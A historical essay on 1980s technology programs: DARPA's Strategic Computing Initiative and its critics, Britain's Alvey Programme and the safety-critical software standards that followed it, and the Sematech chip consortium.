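DARPA then worked out how much computing power the vehicle would need. Its navigator would have to run at least 70 times faster than existing expert systems, which had about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 of them a second. Vision required an even larger increase in speed. In one university experiment, a robot cart making its way down a corridor with obstacles stopped for 15 minutes after each meter to analyze the scene. To move at walking pace, it would have needed a computer about a thousand times as fast. DARPA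 estimated that the military vehicle would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers could run 30 to 40 million. The computers also had to take up no more space than a refrigerator and use less than a kilowatt of power.

The milestones for vision allowed two years for each step:

- by fiscal year 1986, recognize simple terrain and crudely described objects;
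- by 1988, recognize landmarks in simple terrain and match them to a map;
- by 1990, recognize landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain;
- by 1992, carry out reconnaissance while the surroundings change.

Each milestone describes something the vehicle should be able to do, but none sets a limit on errors, such as how many obstacles it may miss or how often it may mistake one kind of object for another. A team could meet the 1990 milestone in a successful demonstration without learning how often the vehicle would fail on other terrain.

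The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle, which had eight wheels, a video camera, a laser scanner and racks of computers. From 1985 it drove itself in public along a paved test road near Denver, at first at about 3 kilometers an hour and later at up to 10, over distances of up to 4.5 kilometers. In 1987 researchers from Hughes took it about 600 meters across rough country at roughly walking pace. No earlier robot had used a map and its own sensors to cross open ground in this way, but the run reached only about one-twentieth of the speed and little more than one-hundredth of the distance in the mission that DARPA had described to Congress. The agency ended the project before the end of the decade.

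Roland and Shiman title one part of their chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". A company that must show visitors a moving vehicle on a fixed date has good reason to tune its software to the test road, even if another method would work better elsewhere. The milestones were meant to reassure Congress that the money was producing something, and a vehicle on a road did that better than a paper on image analysis. Some of the research continued after the vehicle project, though. Carnegie Mellon University, which DARPA had also paid to work on road following, went on to develop a series of self-driving vans.

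### The pilot's assistant and the cuts to AI

The pilot's associate came closer to being useful. According to the Good Science Project, the Air Force largely took over its management from DARPA. Early studies divided the work among five expert systems, which would plan the mission, check the aircraft, assess the situation, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. McDonnell Aircraft received $8.8 million and Lockheed $13.2 million. Both companies covered half the development costs because they hoped the experience would help them win the contract for the next fighter.

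In March 1988 Lockheed's system flew a simulated mission. It found and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot how to evade an attack and released flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight, so it was six times too slow. The team had expected this and was counting on faster computers by about 1990. A second demonstration in November 1989, with less reliable sensor data, also went well. The Air Force then began preparing the system for realistic combat, but that work stalled. By about 1991 it was clear that no squadron would receive it.

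Speech recognition did better against its milestones. The planners wanted a system by fiscal year 1988 that could adapt to a speaker and then recognize sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary in quiet conditions. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had one that recognized 1,000 words with more than 90 percent accuracy, as fast as people spoke.

By then DARPA was losing faith in AI. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist who took charge of its computing office in November 1987, thought expert systems were little more than clever programming. He cut the AI budget heavily and favored parallel computers. Schwartz left in 1989, but DARPA kept its emphasis on parallel machines. In the early 1990s its computing work became part of a wider federal program for high-performance computing, and the name Strategic Computing disappeared.

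The best-known surviving AI project was DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. During the military buildup before the 1991 Gulf War, it helped planners schedule the movement of troops and supplies and revise the schedules when something changed. Defense officials later claimed that the savings had repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. That claim came from the sponsor, and it depends on what the deployment would have cost without DART. Still, the military used DART in a real operation, but not the vehicle or the pilot's associate. DART was also a much safer use of AI, because planners could see and change a bad schedule before any ship sailed.

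### Did the program succeed?

Roland and Shiman argue that the plan itself caused the program's troubles. Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timeline expressed incompatible ideas about how technology advances, a contradiction that Roland and Shiman think "would preclude successful execution of the program". Work in one layer could feed another only if DARPA's managers agreed on goals and methods, and they did not. Roland and Shiman are more cautious about whether the program succeeded overall, because people had supported it for different reasons and the answer depended on what each of them thought it was for.

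DARPA commissioned this history of the program, and the historians had to negotiate for months over who would control the findings. In 1995 a new head of the computing office decided to withdraw the money, reasoning that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one. The historians never got full access to the files and relied partly on papers from former employees' attics and basements. Their independence makes their criticism more credible, although they acknowledge that their dealings with DARPA were frustrating.

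The Good Science Project, which studies how research agencies work, judges the program more favorably. It credits the applications with winning a larger computing budget and finds that Kahn and Cooper both had a point. It also notes that computers improved about as fast as the planners had predicted, even though the predictions were ambitious. This shows that the planners forecast well, but it is weaker evidence that DARPA caused the improvement, because commercial demand was pushing in the same direction. Frederick Brooks, who led software development for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, made this point about commercial demand in an official review in 1984. He recommended backing small, powerful computers, which the market was already developing. Roland and Shiman say that computing did develop this way, and that the program neither foresaw nor led the change.

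### The critics at Xerox

The most persistent opposition came from computer scientists in California. In October 1981, researchers at a Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto started an electronic mailing list to discuss the danger of nuclear war. The next year they founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), modeled on an organization of doctors. Co-founder Severo Ornstein had worked on SAGE, the computerized air defense system of the 1950s. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, explain that Xerox researchers could work on computers without seeking DARPA's money, and that managers there neither supported nor threatened the activists. Few academic computer scientists were in as secure a position.

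Some CPSR members wanted to argue that military computing was morally wrong. Others, including the group's first president, Brian Cantwell Smith, preferred to explain what computers could not do, since the public had reason to trust them on that subject. The technical approach prevailed, and moral conclusions followed from it.

In 1984 Ornstein, Smith and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman published a critique of the Strategic Computing Initiative in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their main argument, as Finn and DuPont quote it, was that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They called this a "fundamental limit on their reliability" and opposed letting such systems make decisions where a mistake could be devastating. Battles are full of circumstances that nobody has anticipated, so programmers cannot write rules for them in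 advance.

CPSR applied the argument to each of DARPA's applications. The land vehicle was officially a scout, but CPSR expected the military to turn it into a robot tank. Someone would then have to write its rules for opening fire, and it would have to tell enemy soldiers from friendly ones and from women and children. CPSR doubted that any AI in the foreseeable future could make such distinctions, whether in a vehicle, a cockpit or a command center.

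Critics of the Strategic Computing Initiative worried most about nuclear war. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. Such a defense might have only minutes to act, so computers would have to make many of the decisions. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) thought that no one could write a program that large without errors, and that the only full test would be a real attack. An error might also set off a war by itself. Many people thought the two initiatives were one program because their names and dates were similar, and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, claimed to have named both. They were formally separate, but DARPA had given critics reason to connect them, because its planners had written that in missile defense "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated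 systems".

Most of these are safety arguments, but the robot tank is also open to a different objection. Some critics opposed autonomous weapons because such weapons would kill people, and making the machines more reliable would not address that objection.

### What DARPA did about the warnings

DARPA's planners agreed with much of the critics' diagnosis before the critics published it. They opened their military case with the failure of a radar meant to track every aircraft in view. In a recent war, the enemy, who owned the same radar, sent in planes in groups of four that suddenly scattered. The computer aimed at the middle of the group, jittered, and lost all four planes. Writing and installing new software took several days. The planners also noted that commanders worried about how autonomous systems would behave between peace and war, when the rules for using force may change quickly.

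Strategic Computing's planners agreed with Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) that ordinary programs broke down in unexpected situations, but they drew the opposite conclusion and argued that the military needed programs that could reason and adapt. Japan's planners had likewise expected intelligence to make computers safer. CPSR replied, in effect, that an expert system is still a program and has the same weakness, even if it looks more impressive. The evidence of the 1980s favored CPSR. The successful demonstrations took place in simulators and on test grounds, and the Pilot's Associate stalled as its builders were preparing it for the uncertainty of combat.

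The plan contains no separate research on safety. DARPA listed eight considerations for choosing applications, including the gain in military strength, the demand each would create for new technology and the involvement of all three armed services. The planners wanted to test AI at a realistic scale so that performance would not change unexpectedly outside the laboratory, and they mentioned reliability and backup components for vehicle computers. They did not ask what harm a system might do if it failed. They proposed to judge finished applications by the services' existing methods, which for the pilot's associate meant comparing pilots' combat performance with and without it on test ranges. Such tests would record crashes and lost fights but would probably miss rare mistakes, such as identifying a friendly aircraft as hostile.

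Roland and Shiman's account of how DARPA won support for the program describes no direct reply to CPSR's article and no change made because of it. Cooper did face similar questions at a Senate hearing on missile defense. Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire at missiles that had just been launched, and whether anyone could inform the president in time. Cooper called the question hypothetical and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden answered that he did not want the program "in the hands of a man like you". Privately, Cooper shared some of the senators' doubts. He thought the missile defense technologies would not work in his lifetime, and he passed as many of them as he could to the new organization that ran Star Wars.

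That transfer moved ballistic missile defense, the most dangerous use of automated decisions, out of DARPA. It did not make the use safer, because the research continued elsewhere. Cooper's motive was to get rid of projects he expected to fail. As the two initiatives became more separate, criticism of Strategic Computing died down.

The nearest thing to an official review was a study by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. It was not very independent, since Cooper's budget paid for it and a DARPA manager served as its secretary. Its chairman, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the program. The panel endorsed the three applications and added others, including electronic warfare and missile defense.

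Two members dissented in part. Brooks thought the plan stressed "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable" and feared that a generation of young scientists would waste their time on problems not ready to be solved. Robert Everett, who had helped to build SAGE, wanted the military to understand its problems better before it bought more computing power. CPSR had similar doubts about AI, but it argued that the applications would be dangerous, while Brooks and Everett argued that they would be useless or late. DARPA could easily ignore the two men's comments because the program was already under way and the comments were deep inside a favorable report.

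Rivalry with Japan does not explain this neglect very well. In the record of how DARPA drafted and sold the plan, no official gives Japan as a reason for setting a warning aside. The program's military purpose probably mattered more. Admirals and generals liked the talk of robot weapons that CPSR objected to, and Roland and Shiman report that the group's opposition improved the program's standing at the Pentagon. The critics were also weakened because computer scientists depended on military money. CPSR members lost opportunities because of their stance, and the organizers of a major computing conference refused the group a booth.

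CPSR had more success a few years later opposing a program that was not driven by foreign competition. The FBI wanted to expand its national crime database, and CPSR argued that the new system would threaten privacy and, because it was unreliable, would wrongly flag innocent people. According to Finn and DuPont, the FBI dropped the upgrade because of this analysis, but their source is CPSR's own president. Privacy was also a stronger objection to a police database than to a weapon, though the argument about unreliable software was much the same one CPSR had used against DARPA.

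## What did Britain's Alvey Programme achieve, and how did research on safety-critical software follow it?

In October 1981, six British observers attended the Tokyo conference on Japan's Fifth Generation project and came home convinced that the Japanese were serious. Their alarm was useful to people who already wanted more money for computing. Keliher found that the research council that funded university science was planning to cut its microelectronics spending by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC and David Thomas of the council's laboratory thought the best way to resist the cut was to propose a much larger national program. Two professors had also begun lobbying for an AI program before the conference.

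In January 1982 Clarke chaired a four-day workshop in Abingdon, near Oxford. The participants, mostly academics and officials, proposed spending £250 million over five years, with AI as the single focus. Later that month company directors met in London to hear about Tokyo. Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, told them he was delighted that no journalists were present. The directors wanted a committee of inquiry, and some of them suggested that John Alvey of British Telecom should lead it. They knew Alvey from his years in military procurement. In July the minister John Butcher told MPs that he had appointed the committee because the technology the Japanese called "Fifth Generation" was likely to be very important to British industry (Hansard, 1982).

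Alvey's committee reported in September and asked for £350 million. It kept most of the workshop's topics but moved money from AI research to subjects the big companies cared about. GEC, Plessey and Inmos, which all made chips, had seats on the committee, while the only university member joined after the first meeting.

| Area | What it covered | Workshop plan (£m) | Alvey plan (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
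| Very large scale integration | Chips with very many components | 65 | 90 |
| Software engineering | Methods and tools for writing reliable programs | 30 | 70 |
| Man-machine interface | Speech, displays and ease of use | 5 | 44 |
| Intelligent knowledge-based systems | AI | 30 | 26 |
| Computer-aided design | Software for designing chips | 45 | 25 |
| Demonstrators | Large trial systems that combined the other areas | 30 | 58 |

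The rest of the committee's money was for education and communications. The field's supporters used the clumsy name for AI to distance it from a damning review that the mathematician James Lighthill had written for the research council in the early 1970s.

John Alvey first wanted to study the market and present something like a business case. He recalled arguing for this for about an hour at the first meeting and then giving up (quoted in Ostler 1990, *The Alvey Programme*, a review of a book by the program's director). The committee instead chose technologies and left the companies to find uses for them.

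Patrick Jenkin accepted the plan in his April 1983 statement on overseas competition. Lord Trefgarne repeated the statement in the House of Lords and added that the Japanese were making "a major national initiative" and that Britain could not expect individual companies to respond alone. According to Hansard, Lord Avebury asked whether Britain might exchange technology with Japan. Trefgarne did not rule it out, but said the present plans did not include it. The peers also asked about money, education, small firms and trade unions, but not about harm that computers might do.

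### Pre-competitive research

Alvey was an odd program for a government that believed in free markets. Keith Joseph, Margaret Thatcher's first industry secretary, had argued in 1978 that governments could not identify winning companies in advance. In 2018, Luke Georghiou of the University of Manchester, who helped to write the official evaluation, repeated a story that GEC's chief executive, Arnold Weinstock, had persuaded Thatcher to back Alvey against her instincts. The program's main restriction also came from ministers' dislike of subsidies. They would pay only for pre-competitive research, which rival firms can share because it comes before any product they would sell against each other, and would not help firms to develop or market products.

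The committee expected rivals to cooperate more easily on work that was further from being sold. Companies had to share know-how with their partners and license results to others in the program on reasonable terms. But the committee never defined "pre-competitive". A scientist told Keliher that nobody knew whether it meant pure research or work in areas where no products or markets existed yet.

In practice, some of the work was close to the market. Halfway through the program, its monitoring officers rated commercial exploitation as good or excellent in 43 percent of the chip projects and 39 percent of the software engineering projects. The officers worked for the program and may have been generous, but companies gave similar accounts. One software executive said his firm had joined because the grants paid for research it wanted to do anyway. The restriction therefore did not keep firms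 from commercial work. It had more effect on the government, which did little to train enough people, involve users or find investors willing to wait for returns.

Europe was planning a similar program at the time. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, conceived ESPRIT in 1979 because European firms were losing ground to American and Japanese ones. He brought together twelve big manufacturers, including GEC, Plessey and the British computer company ICL, and their panels chose five areas: microelectronics, software, office systems, robotics in manufacturing and advanced information processing. This work began before the Fifth Generation project, so ESPRIT did not start as a reply to it. Georghiou regards Alvey as a model for ESPRIT, because Alvey's projects started first and joined companies to universities in the same way. But Keliher found that Alvey's committee had taken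 most of its chip plan from a European draft, so each program influenced the other. Ostler estimates that ESPRIT was about ten times larger than Alvey, and its form of collaborative project became standard in European Union research.

### The verdict from Manchester and Sussex

The research council and the Department of Trade and Industry, which had absorbed Jenkin's department, paid researchers at the universities of Manchester and Sussex to study Alvey while it was running. Guy and Georghiou (1989) described the method to a United Nations audience in *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research*. The team worked from 1983 to 1990, and Ken Guy and others (1991) published the results in *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology*. Studying a program in real time allows evaluators to follow decisions as officials make them, but it also meant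 that this team had to judge commercial results early, about two years after the program officially ended.

According to Georghiou, the evaluators found that Alvey had largely met its technical aims, built up a large community of researchers, strengthened university departments and given British industry AI skills it had lacked. At the programme's peak, about 2,500 people worked on some 210 projects. The evaluators were less impressed by what companies did with the results, finding that few were willing or able to turn the research into products. Academics were particularly critical of their industrial partners, and projects had trouble recruiting and keeping staff.

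The overall conclusion was downbeat because GEC, Plessey and the other leading firms were still losing ground to foreign competitors, and a series of mergers did little to stop their decline. In May 1991 an editorial in *The Independent* argued that the government should support education and training but not try to create "a new pillar of our prosperity" from a weak industry.

This was a severe test for a research program, though Jenkin had invited it by making marketable products the program's aim. The government had then refused to pay for the later stages of making them. The evaluators could show that the research had not been enough to save the firms, but not that it had failed to help them, because nobody knows how GEC and Plessey would have fared without it.

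Brian Oakley, Alvey's director, mostly agreed with the criticism. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he conceded that the program had not yet led to many commercially successful products, and he blamed high interest rates, which discouraged companies from investing. Georghiou has since found some longer-term benefits, and describes Racal's Alvey project on mobile communications as an important step toward Vodafone, the cellular network that Racal opened in 1985. That connection seems doubtful, because Alvey announced its first major collaborative project only in April 1984, and Racal was soon selling an imported car telephone.

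The wish to support British industry also harmed some of the research. Oakley's staff bought researchers a large batch of new, untried GEC computers on what Ostler calls purely patriotic grounds, and Oakley later called the purchase "an expensive mistake". Georghiou recalls another project that stalled because its contract required a British machine instead of an American one that was reportedly much better.

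As Alvey wound down, a committee of industrialists under Sir Austin Bide asked for a much bigger successor, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*. The government announced a smaller program in January 1988. Ostler, who worked on it, puts its funding at less than £60 million over three years, compared with Alvey's £200 million over five.

Safety was not one of Alvey's stated aims, and Georghiou reports no finding on it. But the software engineers worked on reliability, and some of what they produced was useful for safety. A team at Manchester and the research council's laboratory wrote Mural, a program that helps engineers construct mathematical proofs about software. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) reports that the atomic energy establishment at Winfrith took out a license for it.

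### Software in reactors, railways and aircraft

Engineers had long relied on the fact that a bridge that holds a 10-ton truck and a 20-ton truck will also hold a 15-ton truck. They cannot assume the same of software, because a program that handles the inputs 10 and 20 correctly may contain a separate instruction for 15 that is wrong. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a report by a study group for Britain's nuclear safety advisers, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) give this as the main reason successful tests reveal so little about a program's future behavior. They advise engineers to assume that even quite small programs contain design faults.

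Several industries faced this difficulty in the late 1980s. British Rail had a Safety Critical Systems Unit that worked on software and signaling (Apperson, 1995, *Dependable computing and signalling related strategic research*). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, issued guidance on computer controls for industrial plants. Its engineers also studied accidents involving such controls, and P. G. Jones used their findings in *Computers in Chemical Plant* to warn the chemical industry.

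The nuclear case was the most expensive. Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, was the first British reactor whose main emergency shutdown system ran on software. The American company Westinghouse had written about 100,000 lines of code for it. Britain's nuclear inspectors insisted on a check using formal methods, which use mathematics to describe what a program must do and prove that it does so.

A railway signal shows the idea. The engineers first write down a rule that must always hold:

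```
signal = green  implies  section_ahead = empty
```

They then examine every operation in the program and prove that none of them can break the rule. If an operation records that a train has entered the section, changing "empty" to "occupied", the proof fails unless the same operation also turns the signal red. A proof covers every possible sequence of trains, while testers can try only some of them. But it covers only what the engineers wrote down. If a faulty track sensor reports an occupied section as empty, the program can obey the rule and still send a train into a collision. Jones and Thomas, who both favor formal methods, acknowledge that faulty components and mistaken specifications remain serious problems.

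Westinghouse had not used formal methods, so the British team had to translate its design documents into mathematics by hand. They then compared the code with the translation using MALPAS, an analysis program from a Ministry of Defence laboratory. The work lasted from January 1989 to 1993, involved more than 80 people and cost £7 million. In a review, the operator, Nuclear Electric, attributed the high cost largely to the translation and recommended planning for such checks during design.

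Experience with air traffic control supported that advice. Praxis, a software company Thomas had co-founded, wrote a formal specification for an information system for the five London airports before it won the contract. Writing it raised more than 100 questions for the customer about what its requirements meant. The finished system failed so rarely that after a few years the staff had to relearn how to restart it. Thomas had an interest in the story, but two outside researchers later examined the code and records and concluded, with many reservations, that formal methods can contribute to very reliable software.

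### The defense standards and SafeIT

The Ministry of Defence buys software for weapons, ships and aircraft, and it can write safety rules into its contracts. Its officials had been working on such rules since the early 1980s, according to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*. Defence Standard 00-55 set out how suppliers should produce safety-critical software, and 00-56 how they should identify a system's hazards and safety-critical parts. *Safety Management* (1991), an article in a naval engineering journal, explains that the older approach no longer worked because nobody can see the workings of a complex program. Engineers could judge a simple mechanism by looking at it, and they had improved their design rules after each accident.

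In April 1989 an MP asked why the Ministry of Defence did not wait for an international standard. Tim Sainsbury, a defense minister, replied that no adequate standard existed when the work began and that the international effort had started later (Hansard, 1989). *Rationale for the development of the UK defence standards* (Brown, 1990), written from inside the ministry, also cites changes in how it bought equipment.

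The ministry published a draft of 00-55 in May 1989 that would have required suppliers to use formal methods to specify and verify safety-critical software. Several defense companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the draft, but it issued both standards in interim form in 1991 and kept the requirement for formal methods in 00-55. It then applied 00-55 in full to a system that helps helicopters land on ships, and in 1997 it published a final version that used examples from that project.

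Civil departments were working on the same problem through a committee on software engineering. In February 1990, when an MP raised concerns about secret computer code in decisions on public safety, the minister Eric Forth pointed to the committee's working group on safety-related software, which the Department of Trade and Industry and the Health and Safety Executive staffed jointly. On June 8 the committee launched SafeIT, a consultation open until the end of September on the safety of computer-controlled systems (Hansard, 1990).

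The officials mainly proposed agreeing on one general framework before each industry wrote its own rules. They argued that the British Standards Institution could then produce rules for particular industries much faster, and they presented 00-55 and 00-56 as early examples for defense. They also wanted to influence the writers of international standards, and urged British companies of every size to take part. The framework had been in preparation for some time. *Programmable Electronic Systems* (Bloomfield and Brazendale, 1990), presented at an engineers' meeting that year, outlined one. Brazendale worked for HSE. Bloomfield had come from the state electricity company, according to City, University of London's *Professor Robin Bloomfield*, and had helped found a consultancy, Adelard.

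### £12 million for research

The Department of Trade and Industry and the research council then called for proposals for a Safety Critical Systems program. *Kybernetes*, a journal of systems research, announced the program in *Contemporary Systems and Cybernetics* (1991). The department offered £9 million and the council £3 million. Each project needed at least three independent partners, two of them from industry. The program's three headings were technologies, human factors and unification.

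The £12 million was about 6 percent of the public money that Jenkin had estimated for Alvey, and a fifth or more of what the government was spending on Alvey's successor. It paid for research, not for testing products on the government's behalf as AISI does with AI models today. The department and the council also sponsored the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which opened in 1991 and outlived the program by many years. According to the club's *Safety Critical Systems Problems Process and Practice* (2008), its two aims were to raise awareness of safety and to help engineers pass on safety techniques from one industry to another.

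DATUM, one of the funded projects, ran from January 1993 to July 1996 and cost £477,000, according to the Centre for Software Reliability's *DATUM*. The center, at City University in London, worked with Royal Holloway College, another City research group and Lloyd's Register of Shipping, which inspects and certifies ships. They wanted to improve the safety case, the written argument a developer makes to convince a regulator that a system is safe enough to use. For software, that argument has to combine very different kinds of evidence, such as test results, proofs, code reviews and the programmers' track records. Assessors usually weighed these by judgment.

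DATUM's researchers used Bayesian methods, which start with a degree of belief and revise it with each piece of evidence. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a program is safe enough. The program then passes a set of tests that a safe program would pass 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one 50 percent of the time. The assessor's new degree of belief is

0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.88.

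Next, reviewers read the code and find nothing serious. If they clear 90 percent of safe programs but only 30 percent of unsafe ones, the figure rises to 96 percent.

That last step assumes that the review and the tests are independent. If the testers and reviewers relied on the same mistaken specification, they will tend to miss the same faults. If reviewers would clear 80 percent of the unsafe programs that had already passed the tests, the assessor's confidence rises only to about 90 percent. The numbers here are invented, and realistic ones are hard to get because someone has to estimate how often reviewers miss a fault that nobody has found. DATUM adopted Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of these dependencies between pieces of evidence, with probabilities attached, so that the assessor does not count the same evidence twice. Bev Littlewood, who directed the center, also chaired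 the nuclear study group, which in 1998 was still asking for better guidance on what a safety case for software should contain.

### The route to IEC 61508

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets worldwide standards for electrical equipment, was developing SafeIT's general framework. Brazendale (1995) explained the draft standard, IEC 1508 (later renumbered IEC 61508), to engineers in the process industries. The draft covered three sources of failure: parts that break at random, single events that disable several parts at once, and design mistakes, including software errors.

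Under IEC 61508, developers give each safety function a safety integrity level, which limits how often it may fail. At the strictest level, a function that operates continuously may fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours. No developer could show this by testing alone. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95 percent confident that λ is no higher than one in 100 million, testers would need about 300 million hours without a failure, which is 34,000 years on one machine or 34 years on a thousand machines running at once.

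Developers therefore have to rely heavily on evidence about how they built the program, which made the choice of methods very important. The IEC recommended formal methods at the strictest level but did not require them. Jones and Thomas report that major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make them compulsory. Littlewood and colleagues thought a regulator could not conclude that a system was safe just because its makers had followed the standards then available, including the IEC draft. They also warned that engineers could demonstrate only "quite modest" levels of software reliability.

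The Ministry of Defence later moved toward civil standards too. It declared 00-55 obsolete in April 2005 and expected 00-56 to provide the guidance on software instead. Jolliffe (2014) reports in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that this did not work. Engineers kept downloading the old standard, and the ministry decided to bring it back.

### What drove the safety work

Regulators and the Ministry of Defence had the most direct reasons to act, and they acted early. The nuclear inspectors could refuse to license Sizewell B, HSE was investigating accidents, and the ministry was buying software that could kill its own crews. When ministers explained SafeIT and the defense standards to Parliament, they cited danger to people and property and the lack of suitable standards, not a rival country. *Contemporary Systems and Cybernetics* says that concern at conferences and in print across Europe and the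 United States had "perhaps" influenced the funders too.

The Department of Trade and Industry had a commercial motive too. If British engineers helped to write the international standard, British suppliers would already know how to meet it. The clearest evidence comes from a later grant of £285,000 toward a scheme for certifying products under IEC 1508. In Process Engineering's *ICI makes safety case* (2000), the project's leader promises that the scheme will "improve the competitiveness of the industry". Presenting safety work as good for competitiveness probably helped to win money from a department whose job was trade.

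Individual companies often saw their interests differently. The defense firms that fought 00-55 expected formal methods to cost them money, as presumably did the European firms that lobbied the IEC. Thomas recalls a meeting about a new system at Britain's air traffic control service. Someone objected to giving the aviation regulator mathematical proofs of the system's safety, because the regulator might then always ask for evidence that strong.

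The safety program grew only partly out of Alvey. Alvey had strengthened research groups that later worked on safety, and the Centre for Software Reliability lists an Alvey study of software reliability from 1985 to 1988 among the projects that preceded DATUM. The two programs had largely the same funders and the same practice of making universities and companies work together.

But the demand for safer software, and several of the methods, came from outside Alvey. Ministry of Defence officials were already working on their standards when the programme began. MALPAS came from the ministry's laboratory, and the research council had been funding mathematical work on software since the 1970s. Rob Witty, one of the council's managers, brought that interest to Alvey when he became deputy head of its software engineering. Alvey's planners had wanted better software mainly so that British firms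 could sell more of it. Without Alvey, HSE and the Ministry of Defence would still have needed ways to judge safety-critical software, but they would probably have found fewer people in Britain who knew how to develop them.

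## What did Sematech count as success, and how were chemical hazards dealt with?

In September 1986 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group of American chip makers, set up a task force to plan joint research. Japan had overtaken the United States in chip production a year earlier. In August 1987 fourteen companies, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed a consortium called Sematech, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". Congress agreed that December to pay up to half the cost, and expected to give $100 million a year for five years. The members would at least match that through dues, which were generally $1 million to $15 million per company. The Defense Department gave oversight to DARPA, which was also running the Strategic Computing Initiative.

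The case for public money was partly military. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) that a Pentagon task force had compared 25 chip products and processes. Japanese firms led in 12, American firms led in five, and the two sides were level in eight. The task force warned that weapons would suffer if the American chip industry continued to decline. But Sematech's goals were mainly commercial. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, in *A Report to Congress* (1990), called the consortium the country's first large working example of an industry-led partnership "to promote national commercial objectives". DARPA told GAO that passing technology to the military's own chip plants was a secondary aim.

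### Feature size and yield

Sematech promised to put American firms ahead of the world in chip manufacturing by 1993. It set milestones for linewidth, the width of the finest lines that a factory can print on a chip. The first phase would reach 0.8 microns (millionths of a meter), the standard at the time. The second would reach 0.5 microns and parity with Japan, and the third 0.35 microns and leadership. Narrowing the lines from 0.8 to 0.35 microns lets a manufacturer fit about five times as many components into the same area, since (0.8 / 0.35)² = 5.2.

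In mid-1992 Sematech was on course to reach 0.35 microns by the end of the year, using only American equipment. It had set this fixed target in order to overtake Japan, but Japan was improving too. According to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), Sematech and several of its members expected reaching the target only to bring the United States level with Japan.

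Yield is the share of chips on a wafer, the silicon disk they are made on, that pass an electrical test. Japan's higher yields were a main reason for founding Sematech. A speaker in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) recalled that Japanese firms also got 98 percent of their wafers through the production line intact, against 80 to 90 percent in the United States. The yields in this table come from VLSI Research, a research firm. The last two columns are calculated from them, and the cost column assumes that a wafer costs the same to process in both countries, which was roughly true by 1991.

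| Year | US yield | Japanese yield | US cost per good chip, compared with Japan | US share of rejected chips, compared with Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 55% | 45% | 18% lower | 0.8 times |
| 1986 | 60% | 75% | 25% higher | 1.6 times |
| 1991 | 84% | 93% | 11% higher | 2.3 times |

VLSI Research credited Sematech with narrowing the gap in yields from 15 percentage points to nine. The cost comparison also shows a narrower gap, but American factories were proportionally further behind in 1991 than in 1986 in the share of chips they threw away. Japanese yields rose 18 points in those five years without Sematech's help, so American yields would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

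GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) was fairly positive about how the consortium worked. It praised the members' senior executives for following the projects closely and found that relations between chip makers and their suppliers had improved. GAO also thought that Sematech had promised more than it could do in five years on $200 million a year. Sematech's first plan put more than 80 percent of the budget into its own factory and laboratories in Austin, Texas. In 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers, so Sematech moved money to contracts with those suppliers. Two members, Harris and LSI Logic, had preferred the original plan and told GAO that their returns were disappointing.

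### Did Sematech bring the market back?

Sematech and its members generally regarded market share as the best measure of the American industry's competitiveness. American chip makers' share of the world market rose from 34.9 percent in 1990 to 36.5 percent in 1991, according to the research firm Dataquest. By 1996 it was about 40 percent, according to the National Science Foundation's *$10 Million Research Center Aims to Advance Environmentally Benign Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1996). In testimony to a Senate environment committee, Isaacs (2026) put the share held by companies headquartered in the United States at over 53 percent.

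GAO concluded that Sematech's part in the early recovery was "not clear". Market share also depends on competitors' sales. If American firms sell $35 billion of chips in a $100 billion world market, and a slump in Japan then reduces Japanese firms' sales by $5 billion, the American share rises from 35 percent to almost 37 percent even though American sales have not changed.

Several events could have had such an effect. In 1986 Japan had agreed to stop selling chips abroad below cost and to open its own market to foreign makers. The next year the United States accused Japan of breaking the agreement and put tariffs of 100 percent on some Japanese electronic goods. The yen had also risen, which made Japanese chips more expensive, and Japanese labor, land and financing costs had gone up. AT&T, a Sematech member, cautioned that American chip makers usually held or regained share during recessions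 and lost it when the market recovered. The product mix also changed. Intel had given up memory chips in the mid-1980s to concentrate on microprocessors, whose sales grew with the personal computer. In the 1990s South Korean firms took much of the memory business from Japan.

The timing also weakens the claim that Sematech caused the recovery. American market share was already rising in 1991, but the equipment Sematech helped develop was only beginning to reach factories in mid-1992. Sematech's training and common methods for testing machines may have helped sooner.

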